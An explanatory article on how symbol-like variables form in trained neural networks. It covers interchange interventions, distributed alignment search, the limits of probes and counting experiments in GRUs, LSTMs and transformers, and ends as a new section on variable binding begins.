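# How symbol-like representations form during the training of neural networks, and whether they track task performance

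## What it means for a network to contain a variable, and how this is measured

Symbol-like representations are quantities inside a trained neural network that behave much like variables in a computer program, such as a running count or the value assigned to the name x. They form during training without being programmed in, as the network learns only to produce the right outputs. Researchers can now locate such a quantity and change its value experimentally. They study when in training a variable appears, what it is like before it works properly, and whether a network does its task better when its internals match a given algorithm more closely. Answering these questions requires a way to measure that match.

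### Activations, subspaces and checkpoints

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear functions. The network's weights are the numbers in that calculation that stay the same for every input, and its activations are the intermediate results, which depend on the input. The calculation runs through a sequence of layers. The activations of one layer form a list of numbers, or vector, called a hidden state, so a layer of 16 neurons has a hidden state of 16 numbers. A network that processes text receives it as tokens (words or pieces of words) and typically has one hidden state per token at each layer.

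A list of 16 numbers is also a point in a 16-dimensional space, with one axis for each neuron. The axes are not special. A combination such as "half of neuron 3 minus half of neuron 7" is also a direction in this space, and a network may store a count along a direction that combines small contributions from every neuron. No single neuron then looks like a counter, and the same neurons can help store something else along another direction. Researchers usually look for variables in subspaces, which are sets of such directions.

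Training starts from random weights. At each step, the training program feeds the network a batch of examples, measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment during training. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 16 language models, with 70 million to 12 billion weights, together with their checkpoints. Each model trained for 143,000 steps, and each step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. They saved each model at the start, after steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then after every 1,000 steps, which makes 154 checkpoints per model. Each checkpoint is a complete working network, so any experiment that works on the finished model also works on its earlier states. But a model processes about two billion tokens between two late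 checkpoints, so a variable that forms within that gap will seem to appear all at once.

### An interchange intervention worked by hand

A network contains a variable only relative to an algorithm that uses that variable. A symbolic algorithm here means a short, explicit procedure with named variables that a researcher proposes as a description of what the network computes. A causal variable is an intermediate quantity in that algorithm, and changing its value changes the output in a known way. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) introduces the idea with an algorithm that adds three numbers. It first computes S = a + b and then S + c, and S is the causal variable.

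A network that always adds three numbers a, b and c correctly may still not contain the intermediate sum S = a + b, because it might add b and c first, or add all three at once. The test therefore changes the calculation partway through. The experimenter alters the network's run on one input, the base, using a value from another input, the source. If the base is 1, 2, 3 and the source is 4, 5, 6, the algorithm computes S = 3 and outputs 6 on the base, and computes S = 9 on the source. If S becomes 9 in the base run while c stays at 3, the output must change from 6 to 12.

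To do the same operation on the network, the experimenter runs it on the source input and records the activations at the place that might hold S. The experimenter then runs the network on the base input, replaces the activations at that place with the recorded ones, and lets the remaining layers compute the output. If the output is 12, it matches the algorithm's output for this pair of inputs. This operation is called an interchange intervention, though many papers call it activation patching.

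Wrong answers are also informative. An output of 6 means the swap did not affect the result. An output of 15 is the sum of the whole source, so the swapped activations must have carried the source's c along with its S. An output of 9 would suggest that only one of the two addends was transferred, since 4 + 2 + 3 and 1 + 5 + 3 both equal 9.

A single successful swap is still weak evidence that a place holds a + b, because a place that holds b + c can give the same result. On this source, such a place contains 11, and 1 + 11 is also 12. With the source 4, 5, 9, the output should be 12 if the place holds a + b and 15 if it holds b + c. With the source 2, 1, 8, S stays at 3 and the correct output stays at 6, so even a place with no influence on the output would pass. In their experiments on language, Geiger and colleagues therefore singled out pairs for which the swap changes the algorithm's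 answer. For single digits there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source, and the network implements S in the strict sense only if it agrees with the algorithm on every pair.

Trained networks seldom reach that standard, so researchers report a proportion. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network outputs what the symbolic algorithm predicts. If 870 of 1,000 swaps give the predicted output, IIA is 0.87. *PLOT* (2026) uses the same definition but lets the task determine what counts as agreement, so it is worth checking the criterion before comparing figures. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) counts a trial as successful only if the network gets every predictable token in the rest of the sequence right, which is much harder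 than getting a single yes-or-no answer right. Chance levels also differ between tasks. On a balanced yes-or-no task, even a useless swap gives the predicted output about half the time, so an IIA of 0.5 is not evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

The measure is based on the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out in general form. The paper treats the algorithm and the network as two causal models, each a set of variables with a rule that fixes the value of every variable from the values of others. The network is the low-level model, with a very large number of variables, and the algorithm is the high-level model, with a handful. The algorithm is a faithful simplification of the network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network's activations.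 Meteorologists and economists also describe many small-scale variables through a few large-scale ones, but they cannot set the small-scale variables at will. Researchers can measure and set every activation in a network exactly, so the low-level description is already complete, but it is not in a form that a person can follow.

### Rotating before swapping: distributed alignment search

The worked example assumed that one part of the network holds S and nothing else. A trained network may have no set of neurons that holds only S, and swapping whole neurons can then fail even though the variable exists. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two hidden neurons, small enough to check by hand.

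The task is logical "and". Each of the two inputs is 1 for true or 0 for false, and the output should be true only if both are 1. The first hidden neuron computes 0.94 times the first input minus 0.34 times the second. The second neuron computes 0.34 times the first input plus 0.94 times the second. Together they rotate the input by 20 degrees. The network outputs "true" if the two activations add up to more than 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four possible inputs.

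The algorithm has two variables, one for each input. The base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). If the algorithm's first variable takes its value from the source, both variables are true and so is the output. Copying the first neuron's activation from the source to the base in the network gives activations of 0.60 and 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, which is below the threshold of 1.8, so the network outputs "false" and the swap fails. But if the experimenter first rotates both hidden states back by 20 degrees, the base becomes (0, 1) and the source becomes (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), and rotating forward again gives activations of 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, so the network outputs "true". The network did contain the variable, but along a direction at an angle to the individual neurons.

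Here the angle is known in advance. For a real network, Geiger, Wu and colleagues proposed learning it with a method they called distributed alignment search (DAS).

1. The researcher picks a layer, and in a text model usually a token position, and decides how many coordinates the variable may occupy.
2. The symbolic algorithm supplies training examples. Each consists of a base, a source and the output that the algorithm gives after the swap, known as the counterfactual output.
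3. The network runs on both inputs. A rotation re-expresses the two hidden states, the chosen coordinates of the source replace those of the base, the inverse rotation takes the result back, and the network continues its run from there.
4. The difference between the network's output and the counterfactual output serves as the error, and gradient descent (the same step-by-step adjustment that trains networks) improves the rotation.
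5. Once the rotation stops improving, the researcher measures IIA on held-out pairs, which played no part in training it.

The network's own weights do not move at any point. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the division plainly: network and algorithm both stay fixed, and training touches only the alignment between them. In symbols, following Grant and colleagues, the altered hidden state is

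$$h_{new} = Q^{-1}\big((1 - D)\,Q\,h_{base} + D\,Q\,h_{source}\big)$$

The vectors $h_{base}$ and $h_{source}$ are the hidden states from the two runs, each a list of $d$ numbers. $Q$ is the $d$-by-$d$ rotation matrix, so $Q\,h_{base}$ is the base's hidden state in the new coordinates. $D$ is a matrix with ones and zeros on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The ones mark the coordinates that belong to the variable, so $D\,Q\,h_{source}$ keeps only the source's value of the variable. The 1 in the formula is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, so $(1 - D)\,Q\,h_{base}$ keeps everything in the base except the variable. $Q^{-1}$ undoes the rotation, and $h_{new}$ replaces $h_{base}$ in the run. In the two-neuron example, $Q$ rotates by minus 20 degrees, and $D$ has a one for the first coordinate and a zero for the second.

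Held-out pairs matter because a rotation of a 128-number hidden state has 8,128 adjustable angles, enough to fit chance patterns in the training pairs. Grant and colleagues trained each rotation on 10,000 interventions and measured IIA on different ones. The main tables of the 2023 DAS paper give IIA on the training pairs, so those figures are probably somewhat high.

The differences within those tables are still large. In the first task, hierarchical equality, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. A small network learned this perfectly, and Geiger and colleagues tested three algorithms that also solve it perfectly. In a network with 16 neurons per layer, the algorithm that computes both equalities reached an IIA of 1.00 at the first layer. The algorithm that computes only the left equality reached 0.90, and the one whose only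 variable is the identity of the first object stayed at chance, with 0.52. Task accuracy could not distinguish the three algorithms because they agree on every ordinary input. Without a learned rotation, a brute-force search over groups of neurons found an IIA of at most 0.60 for the algorithm that computes both equalities. At the third layer, even the best of the three algorithms fell to chance.

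In the second task, the language model BERT had to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs from it in a single word, as when the first mentions a car and the second a vehicle. DAS found a subspace for the variable "the first word entails the second" with a perfect IIA of 1.00, but a further rotation split that subspace into parts that carried the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. At that point, the network still represented both words and had not yet reduced them to the entailment relation.

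The original form of DAS searches over rotations, which preserve lengths and right angles, so two variables must lie along perpendicular directions. A linear alignment map can also stretch and shear the space, so the directions need not be perpendicular. Grant and colleagues needed this for some of their counting networks. A non-linear map can bend the space as well, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parasite Features* that with no limit on the bending, such a map can match any network to any algorithm.

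### Reading a quantity and changing it

An older and less demanding method is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a quantity from recorded activations. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, probes were most popular between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used them to build a large catalogue of information that networks hold. A probe shows that information is present, but not whether the network uses it. For example, in an appendix to the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues build a version of the adding network whose three hidden units compute a + b, a + b + c and c. The output takes the second unit and multiplies the other two by zero. A probe on the first unit recovers S without error, but if the experimenter swaps that unit's activation from 4, 5, 6 into the run on 1, 2, 3, the output stays at 6.

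That network is an artificial construction, but similar cases occur in networks that learn. AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2022), in *Epiphenomenal representations of abstract rules in a connectionist model*, trained an artificial agent on a task that neuroscientists use with animals, in which the subject compares a picture with one it saw earlier and has to apply a rule. The agent consisted of a recurrent network (one that carries a hidden state from moment to moment) and an associative memory. Some units in the recurrent network came to respond to the abstract rule, much as some neurons in the brain do. Removing these units hardly changed performance, although removing other units in the same network could damage it severely. The published abstract gives no figures. The result shows that the agent could do without the units that responded to the rule. It doesn't show that the agent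 normally ignored them, since a second copy of the rule elsewhere could have compensated for their loss.

Probes can both overstate and understate a representation's role in trained image models. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts up to ten objects in an image with perfect accuracy. The network divides each image into patches and keeps a vector for each patch. In the final layers, probes could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from the vectors for patches containing objects, but swapping those vectors between images had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same patches, yet swapping their vectors could change the answer from one to two, even though the number of objects in view had not changed. With three or four objects, the middle-layer swaps moved the answer towards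 the source image's total but often fell short of it, so they did not transfer a clean count.

Results from language models are similar. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studies a model that infers how expert its conversation partner is. The partner's expertise was easiest to read at layer 8, but changing it there did nothing, while the same change past the midpoint of the network recovered most of the effect. The study used one model and 28 synthetic base conversations, so the layers may well differ elsewhere. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes earlier amnesic probing experiments, in which researchers delete the information a probe has found and observe the model's behaviour. The probe's score was a poor guide to how much the task depended on that information.

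If a probe can read a count from an early checkpoint, the network contains that information by then but may not begin to use it until much later. A rising curve of probe accuracy during training therefore does not by itself show that a variable has formed, in the sense that S is a variable in the adding network. Showing that requires interventions at the same checkpoints.

### Three senses of "tracks performance"

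Once IIA is in hand, the statement that alignment tracks performance can mean three different things, and each needs its own experiment.

The claim that a variable tracks task performance can refer to checkpoints within one training run. To test it, the experimenter measures task accuracy (the share of unaltered trials the network gets right) and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at each checkpoint, then compares the two curves. IIA might rise with accuracy, or it might rise long afterward if the network first solved the task piecemeal and only later came to use a single variable. The experimenter must also choose whether distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a new rotation for each checkpoint or uses one throughout. Learning a new rotation each time tests whether the variable exists anywhere in the chosen layer, while applying the final checkpoint's rotation to earlier ones tests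 whether the variable is already where it will end up. Either way, the experiment covers only one training run, and two quantities that both grow with training will correlate whether or not one depends on the other.

It can also mean that, among different trained models, those with higher IIA score better. In an early comparison of this kind, in the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues trained a BERT model and a simpler recurrent network on logical inference between sentences full of quantifiers and negations. Both fitted more than 99% of the training examples, but on new examples BERT scored 88% and the recurrent network 46%. For almost every intermediate variable, the algorithm that generates the correct labels also described BERT on a much larger share of the inputs than it did the recurrent network. This is what one would expect if the algorithm's structure helps a model generalize to new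 sentences. But the comparison covers only two models, and they differed in architecture and in whether they had previously trained on ordinary text. Either difference could account for both gaps. A stronger design is to train many networks that differ in one respect, such as width or random starting weights, and compare IIA with accuracy across all of them.

The last sense concerns whether one fixed model answers correctly on the inputs where the algorithm describes it and errs on the others. From 1,000 examples, Geiger and colleagues looked for the largest group within which every swap, in both directions, gave the output that the algorithm predicts. This showed where the description holds, but they used only examples that the network had answered correctly, so it remains unknown whether the mistakes fall outside the group. Testing this requires including both right and wrong answers, scoring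 the alignment on each input, and checking on fresh inputs whether the score predicts which answers are correct.

One of these relations can hold without the others. For example, IIA might differ between good and bad models without helping to identify a good model's occasional errors. The 2023 DAS experiments provide no evidence about any of the three relations, because every trained network in them had perfect task accuracy, so performance did not vary.

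In all three designs, some of the correlation comes from the way IIA is defined. When base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so IIA on such pairs equals task accuracy. A network that often fails on ordinary inputs will also tend to miss the counterfactual output, whatever variables it contains. However, Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could raise IIA above chance even in untrained networks that performed at chance, provided the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Still, a joint rise in IIA and accuracy is weak evidence on its own. Cases in which the two differ are more informative, such as a network that has mastered its task while IIA for the proposed algorithm stays low, or two equally accurate networks with very different IIA.

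## Number variables and accuracy in networks that learn to count

Counting is a useful task for comparing accuracy with alignment because a network can count without error in several ways. In *Symbolic Variables in Distributed Networks that Count*, Grant, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured both task accuracy and IIA while training small networks to count. In a 2025 journal paper, Grant and colleagues added wider networks, other architectures and more flexible alignment maps.

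### The task and two rival algorithms

Peter Gordon used a version of the task in 2004 to test people in Amazonia whose language lacks number words. In the version for networks, each sequence opens with a start token, 1 to 20 demonstration tokens, and a trigger token. The network must then produce one response token for each demonstration token, followed by an end token. No token stands for a number, and the network trains only to predict the next token, so any representation of quantity has to come from the structure of the sequences.

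The trained networks also handled the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17, which were left out of training. This is a modest test of generalization, because only the demonstration of four tokens, for example, is new to a network that has already reached a remaining count of four when counting down from 5.

The task has two main variants. In the multi-object variant (the "counting task" of 2024), each demonstration token is one of three kinds, drawn at random, and the response token is a fourth kind. A demonstration of 20 tokens can take about 3.5 billion forms, so memorizing sequences will not work. In the same-object variant (the "copy task" of 2024), the demonstration and response use the same kind of token.

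Grant and colleagues compared the networks with two algorithms that solve the task perfectly. Both algorithms have a variable, Phase, that records whether the trigger has appeared. The Up-Down algorithm, which they called Stack in 2024, also has a variable, Count, that goes up by one with each demonstration token and down by one with each response token. It outputs the end token when Count is 0 in the response phase. The Up-Up algorithm, or Match, instead increases one variable, Demo Count, with each demonstration token and another, Resp Count, with each response token. It outputs the end token when the two counts are equal.

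Swapping variables between inputs can distinguish Up-Down from Up-Up. Suppose the base input so far contains three demonstration tokens, the trigger and one response, and the source contains five demonstration tokens, the trigger and three responses. Under Up-Down, Count is 2 in both because each has two responses left, so swapping it changes nothing and the network should still produce two more responses. Under Up-Up, the base has a Demo Count of 3 and a response count of 1. Replacing its Demo Count with the source's changes the 3 to 5, so the network should produce four more responses. A network that stores only the difference between the two counts will fail this test because it has no separate Demo Count to transfer.

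Swaps cannot reveal some differences between algorithms. A version of Up-Down that adds 1 to Count and immediately subtracts it, before its other steps, responds to every swap exactly as the plain version does. Grant and colleagues treat such versions as the same algorithm.

### Alignment in the finished networks

The 2024 networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), recurrent networks with learned gates that control how much of the old hidden state is kept at each new token. Grant, Wu, McClelland and Noah Goodman trained five of them, each with a hidden state of 20 numbers, from different random starting weights. All five exceeded 99.9% accuracy. The researchers then used DAS to look for each variable in a subspace of 10 rotated coordinates, and tested the rotations on sequences with the four held-out quantities.

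On the counting task, alignment accuracy was 0.94 for Up-Down's Count variable and 0.91 for its Phase variable, compared with 0.40 for Up-Up's Demo Count and 0.35 for its Resp Count. On the copy task, it was 0.52 for Count, 0.60 for Phase, 0.24 for Demo Count and 0.30 for Resp Count.

The baseline for these numbers is well above zero in a recurrent network. A GRU's hidden state holds everything the network retains of the earlier tokens, so if an experimenter copies the whole hidden state from source to base, the network continues as if it had read the source. When both inputs are in the same phase, a swap of Count should have the same result. Grant and colleagues drew positions evenly from the two phases, so about half of the pairs share a phase. A swap that copied everything would therefore score about 0.5 for Count, even if the network had no separate count. For Phase, a swap that copied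 nothing would also score about 0.5, because the phase should stay the same in half of the pairs.

The counting networks' figures of 0.94 and 0.91 are far above that level, which shows that these networks keep the count apart from the phase. The copy task's figures of 0.52 and 0.60 are close to that level. Grant and colleagues took the gap between the tasks as a sign that the counting networks do more than copy a row of tokens. But a row of identical tokens has no content apart from its length, so a network that copies it must also retain the length in some form. The low figures show that a rotation did not find a separable count in the copying networks, but a count may still exist there in another form.

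The 2025 experiments confirmed the main result with hidden states of 128 numbers and with a second recurrent architecture, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). On the multi-object task, Count and Phase reached 0.95 and 0.94 in the GRUs and 0.99 for both in the LSTMs, while Up-Up's two counts stayed between 0.42 and 0.54. A plot of one GRU's hidden states along their two main directions of variation is consistent with these results. The states step along a line during the demonstration, jump sideways at the trigger, and step back along a parallel line towards the start during the response.

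Grant and colleagues also studied a 20-neuron LSTM, restricting each variable to a single direction. The value along the Count direction moved in steps of nearly equal size, one per token. It took an extra step at the trigger, then jumped back two steps to the right value at the first response. The value along the Phase direction stayed near -1 until the trigger and was positive afterwards, though it also varied somewhat with the count. Swapping the values along these directions gave an IIA of 0.83 for Count and 0.85 for Phase.

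In the same LSTM, neurons 12 and 18 looked most like a counter from their activity alone, which visibly rose and fell with the count. When Grant and colleagues copied the activations of both neurons from source to base, IIA for Count was 0.399, and the errors had no regular pattern such as answers that were off by one. One direction spread over many neurons did about twice as well. The two neurons may have done poorly partly because an LSTM carries a second vector, the cell state, from token to token. Copying two neurons of the hidden state would leave the old count in the cell state, which Grant and colleagues included when they ran DAS on LSTMs.

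### The curves during training

In 2024, Grant and colleagues plotted accuracy and Count alignment for checkpoints of the five GRUs on the counting task. Both stayed near 0% at first, then began to rise at similar epochs and followed similar paths. They report that alignment jumped before accuracy in every network. However, the plot supporting this covers only the period when both were below about 15%, and elsewhere in the paper they write only that alignment was "often" a leading indicator. After accuracy reached its maximum, alignment frequently stayed below 100% and continued to vary.

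In the 2025 curves, which cover GRUs of several widths, accuracy and IIA begin to rise from zero at similar epochs and level off at similar epochs, with little change afterwards. Grant and colleagues no longer report that alignment rises before accuracy.

The claim has also weakened. The 2024 paper reports a "strong correlation" between alignment and accuracy, as does the abstract of the first public draft of the 2025 paper. Grant and colleagues dropped the claim from the abstract of the final version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, although a figure caption still notes a correlation. Neither the 2024 paper nor the final journal version gives a coefficient, and the evidence consists of curves that rise together.

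From these curves Grant and colleagues infer that the networks tend towards a simple, unified solution from early in training. They write that if alignment had lagged well behind accuracy, or had kept climbing steeply after accuracy levelled off, this would have suggested that a network first learns many separate input-output pairs, or some more complicated method, and merges them into one count later. They cite a possible explanation from theoretical work by Andrew Saxe and others, in which networks trained by gradient descent tend towards solutions that share pathways. A count used for both the demonstration and the response is one such shared pathway.

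The architecture could also explain this result. A GRU applies the same weights at every token and carries everything it retains in one small hidden state. This leaves little capacity for a separate solution for each quantity, whatever kind of solution gradient descent tends to find.

### How much of the match comes from the scoring

Scoring by the whole answer changes the shape of an accuracy curve. For a quantity of 10, the network must produce ten response tokens and the end token without a mistake. If the network gets each token right with probability 0.90, and errors are independent, it completes the 11-token answer with probability

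$$0.90^{11} \approx 0.31$$

When per-token accuracy rises nine percentage points to 0.99, whole-answer accuracy rises almost sixty points to about 0.90. Steady improvement on single tokens therefore appears as a long flat stretch and then a jump in whole-answer accuracy. This calculation assumes that errors are independent. Real counting errors are not, since most of the difficulty lies in when to stop, but the effect is similar.

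The 2025 paper scores interventions in this way too, so the same distortion affects both curves. A network that always ended its answer one token early would score zero on both accuracy and IIA, even if it held a good approximate count and swaps reliably transferred that count. The curves therefore cannot show when a number variable first appeared. In 2024 Grant and colleagues drew a parallel with work by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who argued that sudden leaps in large language models' abilities can be products of the metric. They used the parallel to support the view that representations lie on a continuum, but did not apply it to the timing of the two jumps in their own results.

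The built-in link between IIA and task accuracy has a simple approximate form for this task:

$$\text{IIA} \approx q \times a$$

where $q$ is the share of swaps that deliver the right value and $a$ is the share of sequences that the network can finish correctly from such a point. Suppose $q$ stayed at 0.94 from the first checkpoint to the last. IIA would then be 0.94 times $a$ throughout, and would correlate almost perfectly with task accuracy although the quality of the variable never changed. For the same reason, even a swap of the entire hidden state, which tests for no separate variable at all, would produce an IIA curve that rises with accuracy to about one half.

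This may also explain alignment's early lead over accuracy in the 2024 results. When a swap falls in the response phase, the network has to produce only the remaining tokens, which are often few. With a source quantity of 10 and a position drawn evenly from both phases, the transferred count is 5 on average. A base in its response phase then needs five more responses and the end token, or 6 correct tokens, while an ordinary trial with the same quantity needs 11. If each token has a 0.80 chance of being correct, the network would succeed on 26% of such swaps and 9% of the ordinary trials. Alignment would therefore seem to develop ahead of accuracy at the bottom of the curve, where the lead appeared, even if the variable and the ability to use it developed together. Scoring unaltered runs from the same starting points would show how much of the lead this explains, but Grant and colleagues do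 not report that comparison.

Low accuracy limits IIA, but high accuracy alone cannot raise it to 0.94. If the GRUs had first learned separate solutions to parts of the task and unified them later, IIA would have jumped to a middling value and then risen slowly after accuracy had reached its maximum. In the 2025 curves, IIA levels off at about the same time as accuracy, so the networks had mostly formed a separable representation of the count by the time they could do the task reliably. There is much less support for the claim that this representation formed first and helped raise accuracy.

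Once accuracy is at its ceiling, $a$ is close to 1 and IIA reflects only $q$. The continued variation in the 2024 curves therefore shows alignment changing while accuracy does not. The networks may have kept adjusting how they stored the count. Grant and colleagues do not say whether they trained a new rotation at every checkpoint. If they did, the variation may also come partly from DAS, with some rotations turning out better than others.

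### Errors that grow with the numbers

A fully discrete variable, such as a counter in a computer program, might be noisy, but its errors would not depend on the values involved. To test whether this was true of the networks, Grant and colleagues intervened on a 128-number GRU. They paired base sequences of every quantity from 1 to 20 with source quantities spaced four apart, and measured IIA for each combination. IIA fell fairly smoothly as the counts grew, and also as the difference between the base's count and the source's count grew. The researchers call a variable with errors of this kind graded, or symbol-like.

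The idea has a precedent in research on children. An older theory held that children master counting through a few general principles, which would apply to every number at once. Later studies found that children become reliable with small numbers first and extend the ability gradually, even within the range of number words they can already recite. Grant and colleagues also compare their result with the graded effects of size and distance that Moyer and Landauer described in adults in 1967, but only the size effect matches the networks. People take longer to compare two numbers when both are large. They are quicker when the numbers are far apart, whereas interventions on the networks failed more often at greater distances.

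The gradient has several possible causes, and only some of them concern how the network stores a count. One is that the network gets more practice with small counts. Sequences of all sixteen training quantities pass through a count of 1, but only those of quantity 20 reach a count of 20. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the training data for the rotation are uneven in the same way, so the rotation may fit small counts better. They did not test either explanation.

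A third explanation for the size effect is whole-answer scoring, which counts an answer as correct only if every token is correct. A swap that sets the count to 20 in the response phase requires 21 correct tokens, and one that sets it to 2 requires three. If each token after a swap is right with probability 0.995, regardless of the count, the network passes 90% of the first kind and 98.5% of the second. Some size effect would therefore appear even if per-token accuracy were the same for every count. The distance effect is harder to explain this way. Scoring answers by how far they are from the predicted length, instead of as right or wrong, would show directly whether swapping in a large count gives the network a slightly wrong number.

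### Equal accuracy with different alignment

Comparing only networks that have mastered the task avoids the built-in link between task accuracy and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), because task accuracy hardly varies among them. Grant and colleagues required more than 99% task accuracy when they analyzed finished networks in their 2025 paper. IIA for the same algorithm still ranged from about 0.1 to 0.99 across these networks.

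GRUs of many widths solved the multi-object task, but those with larger hidden states tended to reach a higher IIA for Up-Down. Grant and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that two variables are more likely to lie along perpendicular directions in a larger space, as a rotation requires. Geometry supports this idea, since the typical cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 77 degrees in 20 dimensions and 85 degrees in 128. However, the 2024 GRUs with 20-dimensional hidden states had already reached an IIA of 0.94, about the same as the 2025 GRUs with 128 dimensions, and the smaller networks scored higher on the copy task. The two studies differed in their training and testing, so these comparisons are loose, but they suggest that the benefit of width depends on the task and the set-up.

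On the same-object task, the type of network mattered far more. Under a rotation, Count reached 0.96 in the LSTMs but only 0.37 in the GRUs, although both had learned the task equally well. The GRUs' hidden states also looked different when plotted. They stepped along a line during the demonstration, jumped back to the start of a parallel line at the trigger, and then moved in the same direction at a speed that depended on the quantity. This pattern does not fit well with either counting down or keeping two ordinary counts.

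Grant and colleagues then replaced the rotation with a linear alignment map, which re-expresses a hidden state $h$ as

$$z = X(h + b)$$

Here $X$ is an invertible matrix and $b$ shifts the origin. An example with a two-dimensional hidden state shows what such a map can do that a rotation cannot. Suppose a network stores the count along the direction (1, 0) and the phase along (0.6, 0.8), which is not at right angles to it. The base has count 2 and phase 0, so its hidden state is (2, 0). The source has count 5 and phase 1, so its hidden state is (5.6, 0.8). Replacing only the base's count with the source's should give (5, 0).

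A rotation can only split the space into parts at right angles to each other. If it swaps the part along (1, 0), the result is (5.6, 0), and the network receives a count of 5.6. If it swaps the part at right angles to the phase direction, the count is 5, but the phase changes from 0 to -1.8. A linear map can use the count and phase directions as coordinates even though they are not at right angles, so it replaces the count exactly and leaves the phase unchanged.

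With linear maps, every IIA for the same-object GRUs rose above 0.95, for both Up-Down and Up-Up. The table gives the IIA for each variable, using the better of two subspace sizes, 16 or 64 coordinates.

| Network and task | Alignment map | Count (Up-Down) | Phase (Up-Down) | Demo Count (Up-Up) | Resp Count (Up-Up) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, multi-object | rotation | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
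| GRU, multi-object | linear | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| GRU, same-object | rotation | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| GRU, same-object | linear | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, multi-object | rotation | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| LSTM, multi-object | linear | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LSTM, same-object | rotation | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| LSTM, same-object | linear | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

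The linear maps find the variables almost everywhere, but they no longer identify a single algorithm. Grant and colleagues suggest this is because a linear map can convert between the algorithms' variables, since Up-Down's Count equals Up-Up's Demo Count minus its Resp Count. This conversion requires the hidden state to still contain the original quantity after the response begins. If it contained only the difference, no map could recover a Demo Count of 5 from a source with two responses left. The multi-object networks therefore seem to retain more information than Up-Down needs, in a form that a rotation cannot separate cleanly.

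Grant and colleagues therefore do not claim that the same-object GRUs have a Count and a Phase in the sense that the multi-object ones do. They conclude only that a researcher can recover these variables with a linear map, change them, and get the predicted behaviour. This kind of control is useful, but it is weaker evidence for a particular algorithm than a high IIA under a rotation.

Linear maps, unlike unrestricted maps, cannot fit every algorithm. Grant and colleagues wrote a third algorithm, Increment-Up, to match the plot of the same-object GRU's hidden states. It covers a fixed distance of 20 during the response and adjusts its step size to the quantity. After a demonstration of five tokens it moves in steps of 4, and after ten tokens in steps of 2, so it arrives after the right number of responses. In a single same-object GRU, this algorithm's Progress variable reached an IIA of 0.58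 under a rotation and 0.89 under a linear map. In a multi-object GRU, it reached 0.72 under a linear map. Increment-Up therefore aligned less well under a linear map than plain Up-Down, which reached 0.99, even though Increment-Up most resembled the plot of the hidden states.

Limiting the size of the subspace restores some of the contrast between algorithms. With a linear map and a single coordinate per variable, Count in the multi-object GRUs still reached 0.94, compared with 0.76 for Demo Count and 0.83 for Resp Count. In the multi-object LSTMs, Count reached 0.92, Demo Count 0.91 and Resp Count 0.95, so Up-Down had no advantage there even under this stricter test.

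Transformers use neither algorithm. A transformer has no hidden state that passes from one token to the next. At each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every position information from the previous layer's vectors at earlier positions. A running count could advance only one position per layer, because the count at the tenth token depends on the count at the ninth, which must be finished one layer earlier. Grant and colleagues prove from this that a running state at position $t$ requires at least $t$ layers. Their transformers had two layers, and the sequences contained up to 20 demonstration tokens.

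A transformer can avoid the problem by recomputing the answer at every step. Grant and colleagues describe an algorithm that does this by giving each demonstration token the value 1 and each response token the value -1, summing the values so far, and stopping when the sum reaches 0 in the response phase. Each token contributes only its own value. To test whether a running count existed anyway, they replaced the entire vector at the most recent position, after the first layer, with one from another sequence. This would have changed everything that followed in a recurrent network, but 96% of the answers stayed the same in the transformers trained on the multi-object task.

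Grant and colleagues then confirmed the summing mechanism in a simpler case, a transformer with one layer and no information about token positions. Each demonstration token in such a network contributes the same amount to the attention total, regardless of its position. By adding the contribution of one more response or demonstration token to the total, they could change when the network produced its end token, with 100% success.

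In the two-layer transformers with position information, IIA was 0.13 for Up-Down's Count and 0.80 for the value of each token. The second figure was not higher partly because, if the trigger always comes directly after the last demonstration token, the network can infer the quantity from the trigger's position without adding anything up. Grant and colleagues trained other transformers on sequences with meaningless filler tokens scattered through the demonstration, at a rate of one in five, which broke the link between position and quantity. IIA for the token values rose to 0.94 in those networks.

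## A transformer that learns to look up variables in short programs

In the counting networks, accuracy and alignment rose together, so we could not tell from the curves how much of the accuracy depended on the variables. Accuracy and alignment are easier to separate on a task that a network can partly solve without variables. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) trained a transformer on such a task and intervened on its checkpoints.

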